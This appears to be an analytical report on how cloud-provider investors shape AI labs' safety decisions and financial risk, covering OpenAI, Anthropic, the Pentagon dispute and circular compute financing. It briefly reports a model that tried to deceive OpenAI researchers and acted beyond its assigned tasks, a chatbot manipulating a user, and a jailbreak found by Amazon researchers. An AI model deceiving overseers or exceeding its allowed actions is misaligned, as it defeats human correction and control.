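The CMA called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of these events. It thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support. But OpenAI's staff and executives organised the petition, and Altman and his team handled most of the discussions with the board. Microsoft had very little direct contact with the directors. It gave its views on the new board only through Altman, and those views did not decide who joined.

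The employees therefore seem to have had more power than Microsoft, though Microsoft added to it by making their threat to resign easier to carry out. Without them, Microsoft would have had a licence and many chips but nobody who had built the models. The employees could still have resigned without Microsoft's help, but they would probably have scattered among several companies, and some might have decided to stay.

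Microsoft also sided with OpenAI's managers and staff throughout the crisis. The crisis is good evidence that an investor without a board seat can help managers and staff defeat a board, but much weaker evidence that such an investor could make them accept something they opposed, such as a larger compute order than they wanted.

A similar dispute at Anthropic would probably go differently. The founders and employees can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust by voting, so they would not need a hyperscaler to offer them jobs. Amazon or Google could have more influence if the founders disagreed, or if employees opposed the founders, because a job offer to one group would strengthen it against the other. But a mass departure could destroy much of the value of either company's stake in Anthropic.

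### The proposal to make Google sell its AI stakes

In November 2024, the US Justice Department proposed a more drastic way to limit this kind of influence. A federal judge had ruled that August that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in internet search. Part of the department's proposed remedy would have required Google to give up its stakes in companies whose AI products could compete with search, including Anthropic.

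Anthropic objected, telling the court that the loss of Google's investment would help OpenAI and Microsoft. The department dropped the demand in March 2025, saying that a ban on such investments could have unintended consequences for a developing industry. It asked instead that Google give notice before making new AI investments.

A forced sale would have ended Google's claim on Anthropic's profits, but it would not by itself have stopped Google from supplying compute or selling Claude. Google had no votes to lose. Under Anthropic's current share structure, a sale to unrelated buyers would create votes, because the shares would become Class A shares. The founders would keep their majority.

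After the sale, Google could also care less about waste, because it would no longer share Anthropic's losses on compute that did not pay off. It could threaten to withhold capacity without worrying about the value of its stake.

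## What the investors did when safety and growth conflicted

Most disagreements between a lab and its investors about how cautious to be stay private, but leaks, lawsuits and a government order have made a few public. Microsoft was less cautious than OpenAI in the early cases, but in 2026 Amazon raised an alarm that led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's best model.

### Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2023

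In its charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI promised that if another careful project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. Staff called this promise "merge and assist". Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, made it his main safety demand during the negotiations over Microsoft's 2019 investment. As the deal closed, he learned that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any such merger, according to his notes, which Tech Brew described.

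The veto protected Microsoft's cloud business, because Azure could have lost the customer Microsoft had just paid $1 billion to win if OpenAI had merged with a lab on another cloud. But an investor with no cloud business would also want to stop a company from handing its work to a rival. There is no public sign that Microsoft ever used the veto. Even so, OpenAI now needed Microsoft's consent to keep part of a safety promise, and Microsoft might lose money if OpenAI kept it.

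In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, using an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 model. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned that the model needed more training and suggested that Microsoft move more slowly, but Microsoft went ahead. The chatbot argued with users and tried to persuade a New York Times columnist to leave his marriage, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*.

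Nadella replied that Microsoft had held the chatbot back at first while it built what he called a "safety harness". He also suggested that some problems would appear only when the public used the chatbot, according to a news report reproduced by HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response centre.

Cloud revenue is a poor explanation for Microsoft's hurry to launch the Bing chatbot. Microsoft ran the chatbot for its own users, so each answer used computing without bringing in a cloud sale. Thurrott's *Report Details Internal Conflicts Over Microsoft's AI Push* suggests that Microsoft instead wanted more people to use Bing, which earns money from advertising. OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to prefer a slower launch, since the chatbot would compete with ChatGPT, which was only two months old.

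Microsoft also tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up this board to check models before release, and OpenAI advised against the test, according to the Indian newspaper Madhyamam. A Microsoft spokesman at first denied that the test used GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that it did.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in Musk's lawsuit about the test. She did not think the model was very dangerous, but said OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

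OpenAI's management was also careless with the board. Altman did not tell the directors about the India test, and McCauley heard of it only informally, after a board meeting. He also told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4 when it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Such omissions contributed to his brief dismissal in November 2023.

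The India test is the clearest known case of an investor skipping a safety step it had agreed to. But it is not clear who at Microsoft approved the test, and a product team could have gone ahead without asking anyone senior. The test was also for the same product as the February launch, so the two cases together provide little more evidence than one.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud services to the US military, and they also sell Claude. Those interests came into conflict in early 2026, when the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful uses" and Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that the contract was worth only about $200 million.

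When Anthropic refused to give way, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk", which barred military contractors from using its models in Pentagon work. The government had never before applied this label to an American company (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026).

| Company | What it did for its customers | What it did for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Kept selling Claude for other work and helped Pentagon customers switch to other models on AWS | Took no public position in its own name, though a trade group it belongs to expressed concern |
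| Google | Kept selling Claude for other work | Took no reported public position on the dispute |
| Microsoft | Kept selling Claude for other work | Filed a court brief supporting Anthropic |

Microsoft had the smallest known stake of the three and supported Anthropic most openly. It asked the court to suspend the label temporarily, arguing that a ban would harm Microsoft and other contractors that had built Anthropic's technology into their products, according to Washington Technology's *Microsoft takes Anthropic's side in DOD fight* (2026). By that account, Microsoft acted largely as a customer of Anthropic.

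Amazon had far more invested in Anthropic but was much more reserved. Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up in a meeting with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, according to two people cited in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026). AWS said it was helping Pentagon customers move to "alternatives running on AWS", The Hans India reported in *Amazon Backs Anthropic AI Despite US Defense Ban*. Amazon could therefore keep much of the computing revenue even if those customers stopped using Claude.

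Amazon may have stayed silent in public to help Anthropic. One investor told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked it to say nothing, and another feared that speaking up would make the dispute worse. These reasons explain less well why Jassy refused to support Anthropic in a private meeting.

Investors with no cloud business behaved similarly. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq discussed solutions with other investors, and some investors contacted the Trump administration to try to calm the dispute, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight*. The investors mainly wanted to avoid a ban covering every Pentagon contractor. A shareholder that sold no compute also had good reason to want that, so Amazon's caution towards the government does not show that selling compute changed its position.

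Anthropic kept its limits and went to court. According to the law firm BCLP, a California judge suspended one version of the label, the government appealed, and in April Anthropic challenged a second version in Washington. None of the three hyperscalers publicly pressed Anthropic to give up its limits, and any private pressure failed.

### Amazon's warning about Fable 5

Three months later, Amazon took a step that cost both companies sales. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had exceptional hacking ability. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards, and reported it to Anthropic.

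On 11 June Jassy mentioned the problem during a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day, Herrera and Nolan reported. The next day the government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. It restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

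Amazon could expect to lose from this because it sold Fable 5 through AWS and held a stake in Anthropic worth roughly $74 billion in the spring. If the ban had lowered Anthropic's value by 5 percent, the stake would have lost about $3.7 billion. An investor that cared only about selling more compute would have told Anthropic about the flaw without involving the government.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) raised the question of why a major investor would harm Anthropic this way. Jassy may simply have been worried. He told Bessent that the hacking abilities of all the leading labs' models concerned him, and a large cloud provider has many customers whose systems attackers could target. This would fit the argument that a hyperscaler is careful because it has a large business to protect.

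Amazon may also have wanted to help the government, an important customer. Politico's source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. But in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Nolan (2026) could not establish whether Amazon ran its tests at the government's request. Amazon would say only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

Amazon told Anthropic about the flaw first, which makes it less likely that Amazon was trying to weaken a rival, although the two companies also compete. At least five other companies also called officials before the ban, and the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls since before the release. Jassy's call seems to have set off the ban, but he may not have expected it to.

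The danger was probably smaller than the government's response implied. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one demonstrated attack. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. A person familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of being overconfident and not taking the problem seriously.

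Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the jailbreak technique Amazon found in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google then began work on a shared scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. One proposed criterion is how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would score low on this criterion.

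Amazon's lack of votes made no difference here, because any company that officials trust on security could have given the same warning, whether or not it owned shares in Anthropic or sold it compute.

### The delays of autumn 2026

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reported that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, it had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and had taken actions beyond its assigned tasks.

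Microsoft does not appear to have commented publicly on the cancellation. It had little reason to object, because it sells OpenAI's models to businesses and would have had to deal with their complaints if the model had deceived them. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before the cancellation. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so Microsoft did not wait long for a better model to sell.

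On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and would wait longer if progress was too slow. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), it was also moving more than 100 technical employees to this work from the teams that build and run its models.

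Amazon and Google do not appear to have responded publicly either. They may have approved, complained in private, or thought the delay too small to matter, since Anthropic still owed its minimum payments.

Anthropic had reasons for the delay unrelated to its investors. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, and that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day it listed. Appearing reckless can hurt a lab that competes for scarce researchers more than starting a training run six weeks late.

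Amodei also proposed requiring labs to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself. The longer wait could trouble a seller of compute more than a single delay, because it would apply to each major advance and could slow the growth in demand for compute for years.

The two delays show that a cloud provider that invests in a lab does not always prevent it from slowing down. They are much weaker evidence that such investors never try, because if one talked a lab out of a delay, the public would probably never find out.

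### Positions on AI laws

Labs and their investors have also disagreed about regulation. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed it in a letter to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, arguing that the federal government should regulate such risks. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Google opposed the bill, and so did TechNet, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Newsom vetoed the bill.

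Anthropic also endorsed SB 53, a narrower 2025 California law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies satisfy the state's rules by following federal or European ones. Both labs expressed support for New York's similar RAISE Act when the governor signed it that December, and both continued to call for a federal law.

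Google's stake therefore did not lead Anthropic to adopt Google's view of SB 1047. The hyperscalers' views on the two later laws are harder to establish, partly because California's lobbying reports list the bills a company lobbied on but not which side it took. A trade group's position is weak evidence of any one member's view, since members can disagree.

Companies without a hyperscaler investor were also divided over SB 1047. Meta opposed it, while Elon Musk, owner of the AI company xAI, said California should probably pass it. Meta had reasons for its opposition other than selling compute to a lab, though such sales may still give a company a reason to oppose similar laws.

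### Labs without a hyperscaler investor

Meta and xAI can help show whether labs face pressure to move fast even without a hyperscaler investor. Meta pays for its AI research mostly out of advertising profits and runs its own data centres. xAI, which Musk founded and SpaceX bought in early 2026, also built its own data centres.

Neither xAI nor Meta has been especially careful. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) noted that xAI's Grok chatbot has posted racist messages and generated explicit images of children. Campbell testified that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's, but called this speculative. In August 2025 Meta confirmed that its internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and said it had removed those passages after a reporter asked about them.

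Competition and a dominant founder's wishes could explain such behaviour even without a supplier-investor. However, the failures at Meta and xAI involved products already in public use, so they are weaker evidence of how much risk either company would accept in training a much more powerful model.

The comparison is also imperfect because these companies own much of their computing capacity. Meta pays no cloud provider's margin on the capacity in its own data centres, so it may also want more compute than a lab that rents it, but it bears the whole loss when compute is wasted. xAI also has a supplier among its investors, Nvidia, which sells it chips.

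## Whether circular finance is a danger to diversified owners

A universal owner, whose portfolio covers the whole market, can measure the damage from a financial crisis more directly than the damage from an AI catastrophe, because most of the loss from a financial crisis appears in the prices of shares and bonds it owns. If OpenAI or Anthropic could no longer pay for the compute it has ordered, the damage would start with its suppliers, several of which also own part of the company.

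### One customer in three parts of the accounts

A lab can improve a supplier-investor's accounts in three ways. When the lab signs a contract, the supplier adds the sum to its backlog, the amount customers have agreed to pay for services it has not yet provided. As the lab uses the capacity, the supplier moves that sum from backlog to revenue. If new investors pay a higher price for the lab's shares, the supplier may record a gain on the shares it holds.

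In a hypothetical example, a supplier buys 10 percent of a lab for $1 billion, and the lab signs a five-year contract for $5 billion of compute.

| Event | Backlog at year end | Revenue in the year | Gain or loss on the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1: the lab signs and uses $1 billion of compute | $4 billion | $1 billion | zero |
| Year 2: the lab uses another $1 billion, and its value doubles | $3 billion | $1 billion | +$1 billion |
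| Year 3: the lab fails before using any more | zero | zero | −$2 billion |

The supplier's backlog, revenue and investment gain in year 2 all depend on one customer, so an outsider would be wrong to treat them as three separate signs of health. Reporting all three breaks no accounting rule, and the supplier never counts the same dollar in both backlog and revenue at once.

Gains on shares can also distort a company's profit. Amazon's profit fell to $20.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 because the previous year's figure had included gains on Anthropic, according to *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026). Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic preferred shares by only $39 million in the latest quarter, but the listing has since set a much higher price. If Amazon values those shares at $83, it will record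 a gain of about $44 billion, more than twice its third-quarter profit.

Microsoft's investment in OpenAI works differently, because Microsoft records its share of OpenAI's profits and losses. The investment reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025 but added slightly to it a year later. Partly for that reason, net income grew 32 percent, compared with 18 percent without the investment, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*.

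The adjusted figure gives a better idea of Microsoft's own business, but it makes sales to OpenAI look more profitable than they are. Suppose OpenAI spends an extra $1 billion on Azure and earns nothing from it. OpenAI's loss grows by $1 billion, and Microsoft's share of that is about $230 million to $270 million. The adjusted profit includes what Microsoft earned on the sale but leaves out its share of the loss.

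### How much of the backlog comes from two labs

Amazon told investors that AWS had a backlog of $578 billion at the end of September and called it diversified, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026). Microsoft reported a commercial backlog of $677 billion, up 73 percent in a year. The table divides the labs' announced commitments by these totals.

| Supplier | Backlog | Anthropic's share | OpenAI's share | Both labs |
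|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $578 billion | 19% | 24% | 43% |
| Microsoft | $677 billion | 7% | 37% | 44% |

These shares are probably somewhat too high, because the labs have already used part of what they ordered and a supplier may leave sums that a customer can cancel out of its backlog. Amazon has not published OpenAI's share of the AWS backlog. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog.

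Amazon has some grounds for calling its AWS backlog diversified. The backlog was $496 billion at the end of June, according to *AWS backlog reaches US$496 billion; Amazon to double power capacity by end-2027* (Chen, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed their big contracts by then, and those contracts made up half of that total. Other customers probably supplied much of the growth since, although either lab could also have ordered more. But the two labs, which both need to keep growing quickly, still account for around two-fifths of the revenue AWS has under contract.

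### The Bank of England's warning

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warns that the rapid growth of "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" AI financing makes stress in one area more likely to spread to another.

The Bank of England expected hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That would be over twice as much as the year before and about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Chip makers and data centre operators are borrowing as well, and together with the hyperscalers they are borrowing more than the British government.

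The Bank also estimated that the hyperscalers' debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion. It defines hyperscalers more broadly than usual, as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). The total includes leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, and the Bank did not present it as a forecast of losses. Some of the most profitable companies in the world owe much of it.

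The word "opaque" has better support than the $4 trillion figure. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with the 2026 SEC filings of its suppliers, investors and landlords, and found 18 relationships. Both sides named each other in only four of them, and neither Alphabet nor Microsoft named Anthropic. An index fund therefore could not add up its exposure to Anthropic from the filings of the companies it owns.

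Recent events partly support the view that the system can cope. Companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion of value in one week in November, and prices then partly recovered. Some hedge funds made the fall worse by selling to reduce their debts, but the Bank of England found only limited effects on other markets. It thought a larger shock could force investors to sell government bonds too, which would hurt the supposedly safe part of a universal owner's portfolio.

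### Lucent, Nortel and their customers

In the late 1990s, telephone equipment suppliers such as Lucent and Nortel lent new telephone companies money to buy the suppliers' equipment, with bad results. In 1998 Lucent agreed to finance up to $2 billion of purchases by Winstar, an American company that was building a wireless network. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, soon after Lucent refused to lend it more.

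The court case that followed is a rare documented example of a supplier pushing a customer to buy too much. Judges found that Lucent had made Winstar order equipment before Winstar needed it, so that Lucent could report more revenue. In 2009 an appeals court upheld an order that Lucent return $188 million Winstar had paid it a few months before going bankrupt. Nortel's shares fell by more than 99 percent between 2000 and 2002, but bad loans to customers were only part of the reason, because demand for network equipment had also collapsed everywhere.

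Today's arrangements differ from Lucent's in ways that mostly make them safer. Lucent lent money that Winstar had to repay, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft have mainly bought shares, or notes that will probably become shares. A lab does not have to repay its shareholders if its shares lose value. Lucent's equipment also went into its customers' networks, whereas a cloud company keeps its data centres and can rent them to someone else.

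However, the cloud company has to build those data centres before the lab pays for them, and it may borrow to do so. Financing the lab with shares instead of loans therefore avoids one kind of debt, but the construction can add another.

### Whether customers now pay Anthropic's bills

Winstar depended on Lucent's money because its own customers never paid it enough. Anthropic was in a similar position until recently. In the first half of 2025, its compute and infrastructure costs were about twice its revenue, but a year later they were 55 percent of its $16.3 billion revenue, according to Zinner. Revenue had grown 14-fold in that time, and these costs less than fourfold. Kahn's figures for the computing used for research and for serving customers add up to more, about 74 percent of revenue, but customers' payments covered that too.

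Rijo reported that by September more than 1,900 of these customers had each brought in over $1 million in revenue in the previous 12 months, and about 250 had brought in over $10 million. Some of the revenue is still circular, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft buy Anthropic's models for their own use.

The third quarter was less reassuring, with revenue growth slowing to 47 percent from 144 percent in the previous quarter and price cuts and discounts costing Anthropic about $600 million, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, after costs that included $5.0 billion for short-term compute and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

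The payments due over the next year are a harder test than past costs. Anthropic has committed to pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September. To keep that at 55 percent of revenue, it would need to earn about $127 billion in those months, which means growing by roughly 27 percent every quarter. If it grew by 15 percent a quarter instead, the payments would take up about 72 percent of revenue. (The comparison is rough, because a company does not always record a cost in the year it pays for it.)

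Anthropic could survive a bad year or two. Its reserves and the money from its listing total well over $230 billion, enough to make payments at next year's rate for more than three years with no revenue and no other costs. The three hyperscalers provided roughly a fifth of all the money it has raised, so most of this cushion is not circular.

### Why OpenAI's figures look worse

OpenAI cannot yet give the same answer. According to Bishop, Microsoft recorded $10 billion from OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, of which about $8 billion was probably for computing. That $8 billion equals 80 percent of OpenAI's revenue that quarter, and it went to a single supplier.

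OpenAI also has to pay its staff and its other cloud providers, so investors must be covering part of its bills. PitchBook (2026) found a similar gap before Anthropic filed its prospectus. For each dollar of capital, Anthropic had 37 cents of annual revenue and OpenAI had 16 cents. Neither company had produced any free cash flow over its lifetime, but Anthropic had spent only a small part of what it raised.

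Amazon's deal with OpenAI is close to a simple circle, in which a supplier pays for its own sales. If OpenAI spreads its $138 billion of AWS spending evenly over eight years, it will pay about $17 billion a year. Amazon's first $15 billion investment would cover about the first 10 months, and the full $50 billion would cover almost three years. After that, the money has to come from customers or other investors.

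Microsoft also gives OpenAI trade credit. OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June, according to Prior. That equals about three months of OpenAI's average bill for that year, which is normal for a large customer, but Microsoft could lose several billion dollars in unpaid invoices if OpenAI suddenly ran out of money.

OpenAI raised $122 billion in a funding round that closed at the end of March and a reported $11 billion in November, so it does not seem close to failure. But its ability to pay depends on investors staying enthusiastic much more than Anthropic's does.

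### How a failure would spread

On these figures, Anthropic is less likely to fail than OpenAI, but its failure would be easier to trace because its contracts are public. Suppose that in a few years cheap rival models halve its revenue and investors refuse to buy new shares.

Anthropic's share price would fall long before the company missed a payment. A 90 percent drop from the early December price would reduce Amazon's position from $417 billion to about $42 billion and Google's from $212 billion to about $21 billion. Amazon's position would still be worth more than the $18 billion it paid, while Google would have lost about $12 billion of the $33 billion it paid. Anthropic would keep making its minimum payments out of its reserves.

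When the reserves ran out, Amazon would lose about $11 billion a year in revenue and remove the unpaid years from its backlog. Most of the data centres' costs would continue. At the average AWS margin, the lost revenue would have produced a profit of $4.3 billion a year. If Amazon rented the capacity to other customers at half the price, it would instead lose about $1.2 billion a year.

Other customers might pay more than half. Amazon told investors in October that short-term capacity on an older generation of its AI chips was selling for more than it had in the first half of the year. But that was during a shortage, and a price war that ruined Anthropic could also make other labs order less.

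Either way, Amazon could bear the loss, since AWS alone earned $17.8 billion in a single quarter. Microsoft would suffer more if OpenAI failed. If Microsoft lost the whole $10 billion of quarterly revenue and saved no costs, its operating profit would fall by about 22 percent, but it could still pay its debts.

Smaller suppliers are much more exposed. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic's yearly commitments equalled 1.5 percent of total revenue at Amazon, 39 percent at both Broadcom and the internet company Akamai, and 63 percent at SpaceX. At Nscale, a data centre company, they were about 23 times total revenue. Such a company has little other revenue to rely on if Anthropic stops paying.

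Lenders would come next. According to Cape Fear Advisors, a company set up to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it. If the rent stopped, Broadcom would have to honor its guarantee, and repayment of the other $6 billion or so would depend on what the chips could still earn.

| Loss | Who bears it first | Who else could bear it |
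|---|---|---|
| Fall in the lab's share price | Amazon, Google and the lab's other shareholders | Index funds, which own the lab and its investors |
| Unpaid bills and idle data centres | The cloud company | Chip makers and builders, if it cancels orders |
| Unpaid rent on leased chips | Broadcom, up to its guarantee | The lenders |
| Contracts with small data centre companies | Those companies' shareholders | Their lenders and landlords |

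Cancelled orders could do the most damage. Herrera reported that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta expect to spend more than $700 billion on property and equipment in 2026. If a lab's failure led them to cut that by a quarter, their suppliers would lose about $175 billion of orders a year, two and a half times what Anthropic is due to pay in total over the next 12 months. The hyperscalers would protect their own cash by passing the loss to chip makers, construction firms and power companies.

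A universal owner holds shares in all of them, and it bears the hyperscalers' own losses too. But its direct loss would be limited. A 90 percent fall in the total value of claims on Anthropic would destroy about $2 trillion, so an index fund would lose at most 2 percent in the $100 trillion market of the earlier examples. Someone who owned only Amazon would lose about 13 percent, because Amazon's stake would fall by $375 billion and the company was worth about $2.9 trillion in May. The index fund would lose as large a share only if the failure spread until the whole market had lost $13 trillion.

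Amazon has more reason than an index fund to keep Anthropic solvent if only the direct loss from a failure is counted. But the index fund has more reason to care how far losses would spread to other companies, and therefore about debts, guarantees and disclosure at companies that Amazon does not own.

A fear of financial crisis can also make a universal owner less cautious about AI. A long pause in development would probably slow a lab's revenue while its minimum payments continued. A pause that lowered the risk of an AI catastrophe could therefore raise the risk of a default. Anthropic's reserves make a delay of a few months easy to afford, but not a pause of several years. Contracts could reduce this conflict by letting a lab postpone payments during a safety pause, which would move part of the cost to the supplier.
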